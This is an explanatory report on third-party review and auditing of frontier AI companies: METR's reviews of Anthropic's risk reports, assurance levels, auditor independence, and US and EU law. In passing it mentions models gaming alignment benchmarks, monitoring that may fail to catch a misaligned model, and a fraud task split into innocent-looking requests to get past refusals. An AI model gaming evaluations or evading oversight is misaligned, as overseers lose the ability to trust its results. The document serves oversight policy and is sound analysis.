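The same thing happened in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even the procedural question of whether the models had reached a threshold depended on judgement.

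METR accepted the company's rating each time, which a sceptic could attribute to leniency. Readers would learn little from that agreement alone, but METR, unlike the issuer of an ordinary certificate, also published its reasons. It agreed because the models were not yet very capable, so readers know to stop relying on its agreement once that is no longer true.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to game the benchmark. If Cotra is right, a careful outside opinion is about the best anyone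 can get for now, and calling it an audit would overstate what it can establish.

### What a procedural audit would have found

The three kinds of check would have dealt with Anthropic's report quite differently:

| Question | Audit of procedure | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the right people approve the report? | Yes or no, from the records | Yes or no, if the company's own rules require approval | Outside its scope |
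| Did monitoring cover every internal AI agent? | Would find gaps, given access to the logs | Might find gaps in a sample | Had only the company's account |
| Would monitoring catch a misaligned model? | No answer | Whether the company set itself a measure and reviewed the results | Less reliably than the public evidence suggests |
| Is the risk of catastrophe low? | No answer | Whether the responsible managers assessed and accepted it | Probably, mainly because the models are limited |

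Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A certifier could have read the Risk Report as excellent evidence of a working process, because the company had identified a risk, rated it, listed the weaknesses of its own argument and invited criticism. All of this is compatible with METR's view that the argument was inadequate.

Checking procedure is still useful. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also points to an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. An auditor who compared the company's rules with what its systems were doing each month might have found both problems without any theory of misalignment.

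METR's October team could not have done so, because it had only a document. If Anthropic's internal report had misdescribed its monitoring, the reviewers would have assessed an argument about a system that did not exist. Outside review therefore needs both procedural auditors, who can establish the facts an argument about risk depends on, and substantive reviewers, who can say whether those facts support the conclusion.

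### Whether METR is independent enough

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it did not have the SOC 2 auditor's usual problem of being paid by the company it audits. But METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026).

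*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has.

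The last objection seems the most serious. An evaluator that depends on a company for access could lose that access by offending it, even if the company doesn't pay for the review. The published reviews are some evidence against timidity, since a captured examiner wouldn't usually write "far from adequate". They are weaker evidence of what would happen if METR rated a risk "high" just before an expensive release.

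Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Having several evaluators would make it harder for a company to punish one of them for reporting bad news. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the usual control of shareholders, could also have requested an external review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not.

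### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier-model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When the company releases a new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that hardly uses them could probably comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

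A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write "may consider" rather than "will" in their frameworks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer whose "low" risk rating later proved wrong would have a defence if the rating had been honest and reasonable at the time.

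New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. Like California's law, it requires large developers to explain their use of outside assessors but does not require them to commission an audit. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

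The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. It is voluntary, but a developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risks. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they looked for suitable evaluators and found none. They also agree to assess for themselves, at least once a year, whether they followed their own framework (adherence, a question of procedure) and whether it is good enough (adequacy, a question of substance).

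Evaluators under the code test the model but do not have to judge the company's whole argument about risk, which METR did. The company sends that argument to the EU's AI Office in a report, together with any reports from outside evaluators. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Anthropic chose to allow what Jurkovic and colleagues did in October, and none of the three regimes requires it.

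### Staff who talk to evaluators

An outside reviewer also needs employees who will answer questions frankly. A company may have good reasons to control how employees share confidential information, even with an evaluator it has invited. But an employee who is unsure which answers are permitted will probably say less, and the evaluator cannot easily tell that something was left out.

California's law protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

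## Assurance levels: a proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

A reader who knows only that METR "reviewed" a company's safety case cannot tell whether the reviewers read one document or spent months inside the company. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, had co-founded a think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote audits of AI companies. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing.

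The level rates the audit, not the company. An auditor who spent two years inside a company and found its safeguards very poor would still have done a level 3 audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also uses a four-step scale, but that scale rates the AI system, and the weakest stage of the system's life cycle determines the overall rating. A "2" means the system falls short of basic industry expectations.

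### What each level involves

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; an overview of its safeguards; a few key staff | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
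| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size |
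| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it is trying to evade it |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures highly uncertain.

Suppose a company says that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. At level 1, the auditor tests the model the company supplies. At level 2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, asks who approved the release, and checks that customers are using the same model. At level 3, the auditor would know whether the company had a second, more dangerous model. At level 4, the auditor would know even if the company had tried very hard to hide it.

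Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it matches best current practice, so companies can start now. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. For the leading companies, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal because the most capable systems are the least understood and mistakes about them could do the most damage. A leading company might be, for example, one that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

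*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of level 2 and above as the broadest in the literature, but points out that no proposal checks whether staff understand what they have built. If AI did most of the research, an engineer could answer an auditor's questions sincerely and still be wrong.

### Why levels 3 and 4 are out of reach

At the higher levels, the auditor has to verify that the company has left nothing out, which is much harder than checking what it provides. An employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick or switch off a safety feature in seconds.

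An auditor could look for hidden models by accounting for all of a company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can explain 97% of their use, leaving the equivalent of 3,000 chips unexplained. If its largest model took three months to train on 10,000 chips, the unexplained capacity could train another model of that size in ten months. For this check to work, the accounts would have to be far more than 97% complete, and the auditor would need a way to verify them.

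Cryptography might help, because a company could prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but these proofs are still too slow to be practical at scale. Researchers have also tested models inside secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the company, but only small models that weren't used in products. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

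### Right about the part, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be accurate about what it covered and still mislead people about the company's overall risk.

An audit of a developer's public chatbot can be accurate and still miss the developer's riskiest system. Developers keep many versions of their systems at once, including test builds, internal tools and models adapted for one customer, and the public version is often the safest. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot refuses every dangerous request, while the developer's researchers use a stronger version that has no filters and can change the company's code.

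Settings can also change after the audit. Say a filter blocks every request it scores above 0.5 for danger, and the auditor finds that it stops 95% of attacks. A month later, after customers complain about needless refusals, the company raises the threshold to 0.8. The model keeps the same name and weights (the numbers that training produces), but the 95% figure no longer applies.

Assessing the parts of a system separately can miss harm that arises when they are combined. A model might refuse to plan a fraud but agree, in three separate conversations, to draft a polite payment reminder, summarise a list of suppliers and imitate a finance director's style. Anyone who puts the three answers together has most of what the fraud requires. Criminals have already split harmful work across several accounts like this. Separate assessment can also overstate risk, because a model that looks alarming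 in isolation may do little harm behind strong controls.

Finally, the auditor may check security at the wrong boundary. The service that customers log into may have good passwords, usage limits and monitoring, while the model's weights are stored on a research server that 400 employees and contractors can read. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the protections the auditor tested. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

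The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covered only the Leeds office of the loan-model company had the same weakness. To avoid it, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. But auditors can do this thoroughly only at the higher levels. At level 1 the auditor looks at one system and knowingly accepts the risk of several of these errors. At level 2 the auditor can confirm that the audited model is the one in use, which rules out some changes of settings. The baseline recommended for the whole industry therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved.

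### Safeguards against box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding lapses or drops to a lower level until someone reviews it again. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, do extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and use software to monitor the settings that change daily.

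If a company makes 20 changes a month and each has a 2% chance of invalidating an audit finding, the finding has a 67% chance of still being valid after one month and only a 30% chance after three. It is hard to decide which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus, and a company will usually prefer to call a change minor.

They also want auditors to choose their own tests and pass marks, and to widen the audit if they find something worrying. Ideally, auditors would register their criteria before seeing any results. The company would promise not to read, keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. To check, the auditor could plant distinctive strings of text among the questions and see whether a later model reproduces them. This would slow the contamination that ruins public benchmarks.

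To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the proposal would standardize contract terms so that no auditor could win work by accepting less access. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, the lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI auditors could not stay under such a limit because there are so few companies to audit.

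At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. This could be insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large customers or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. However, the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports a central pool combined with random assignment and repeat measurements.

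The paper treats insurers as natural funders of audits, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $5 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of catastrophic risk. There is also a conflict of interest, because the insurer AIUC is one of AVERI's funders, according to Fortune (2026), and two AIUC employees co-wrote the paper.

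Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the verdicts. The body would be a nonprofit that could pay staff more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. A separate accreditation programme would give individual auditors a basic qualification, with further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity.

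### The record in other industries

The paper's appendix on other industries gives these safeguards mixed support. Letting testers choose their own methods has worked well in penetration testing, where outsiders regularly find holes that skilled in-house teams have missed. A failed attack is weaker evidence that a system is secure, because a hostile state could put in far more effort than the hired testers did.

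Repeated checks are normal in food safety. Farmers, factories and regulators each test milk, so one will probably catch what another misses. The system can still fail badly, as it did in China in 2008, when contaminated formula put thousands of babies in hospital. Many Chinese shoppers still preferred foreign milk more than a decade later.

Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates what can happen when a company largely checks itself. Boeing came to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts on the regulator's behalf, and 39% of respondents to internal surveys reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. This is a strong argument against self-certification, although it does not prove that an outside auditor would have found the fault.

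Voluntary certification can become widespread if buyers want it. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Even so, getting every manufacturer to take part has often required regulation.

The PCAOB's record is less encouraging. Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its inspectors have repeatedly criticised audit firms for inattention to detail and box-checking. The inspectors do find bad audits, but two decades of inspection have not got rid of them. Financial audits also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, which audits at levels 3 and 4 are supposed to detect.

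Advocates of auditing picked these case histories for their lessons. The payment of auditors is the only safeguard that comes with a comparison of similar companies with and without it.

### Objections and replies

The fee is small for a large developer. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of $500 million in yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues concede that a small start-up might give up on launching a product rather than pay. They would match an audit's depth to the risk and automate what they can, but they admit that rising stakes could use up the savings. Their estimates also do not separate out the company's own staff time, which might cost more than the auditors.

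The shortage of auditors looks worse for the higher levels. Perhaps a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If a $1 million audit pays for four person-years, six leading companies would need 24 person-years of work annually, which the field could probably manage. It could not provide level 4 audits of every developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and pairing accounting firms with specialists. They would also let people who have recently left AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit, which would ease the shortage by relaxing independence rules. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and more staff would not solve that problem.

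Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, while others worry that companies will use secrecy to hide bad results. Under the proposed compromise, auditors would read sensitive material on the company's premises, or divide it among themselves so that nobody sees everything. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. This is reasonable, but the public would still have to rely on the auditor's honesty, which makes the rules on payment and independence more important.

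Capture is a serious danger when auditors depend on a handful of very rich clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, and that the oversight body have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both AI and auditing. They also want several governments to have a say in appointing the board. All of this would take years to set up, and until then the main pressure on auditors would come from customers, investors and insurers.

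The levels could also mislead. A company might put "independently audited, AAL-1" on its home page, and few customers would know that the auditor had taken most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues answer that each report must state its level, scope and exclusions, and that the public summary should follow a standard format. But accountants have long explained the limits of their audits, and much of the public still believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Some other professions would not call a level 1 engagement an audit, and the term "limited review" would probably mislead fewer people.

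### Laws and pilots by December 2026

No company seems to have announced an audit at level 2 under that name. Anthropic came closest when it gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, since the paper suggests embedding auditors in a company as a simple form of continuous monitoring. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors that includes METR and AVERI, has published a voluntary checklist on independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the checklist does not require access to a developer's code, development process or staff.

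On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the auditor must decide whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

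The May text of the Illinois bill, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), resembles the January proposal in several details. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the text does not set a level of assurance. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The audit measures compliance with the law, which mainly requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company whose framework only promises to "consider" things could pass.

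Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a state register of AI auditors, due by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits that the laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A California State Senate press release describes the framework for verification organisations as voluntary. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

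*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. No government seems to have created a body to inspect or repeat frontier AI audits the way the PCAOB inspects financial audits.

The federal government relies on voluntary pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge sets no date for finishing the work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the auditors may be hired a month before there is much for them to audit against.

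Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit these auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if the government required accreditation, but the question is fair, because a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a level 1 audit, or something weaker, with an auditor it chose itself.
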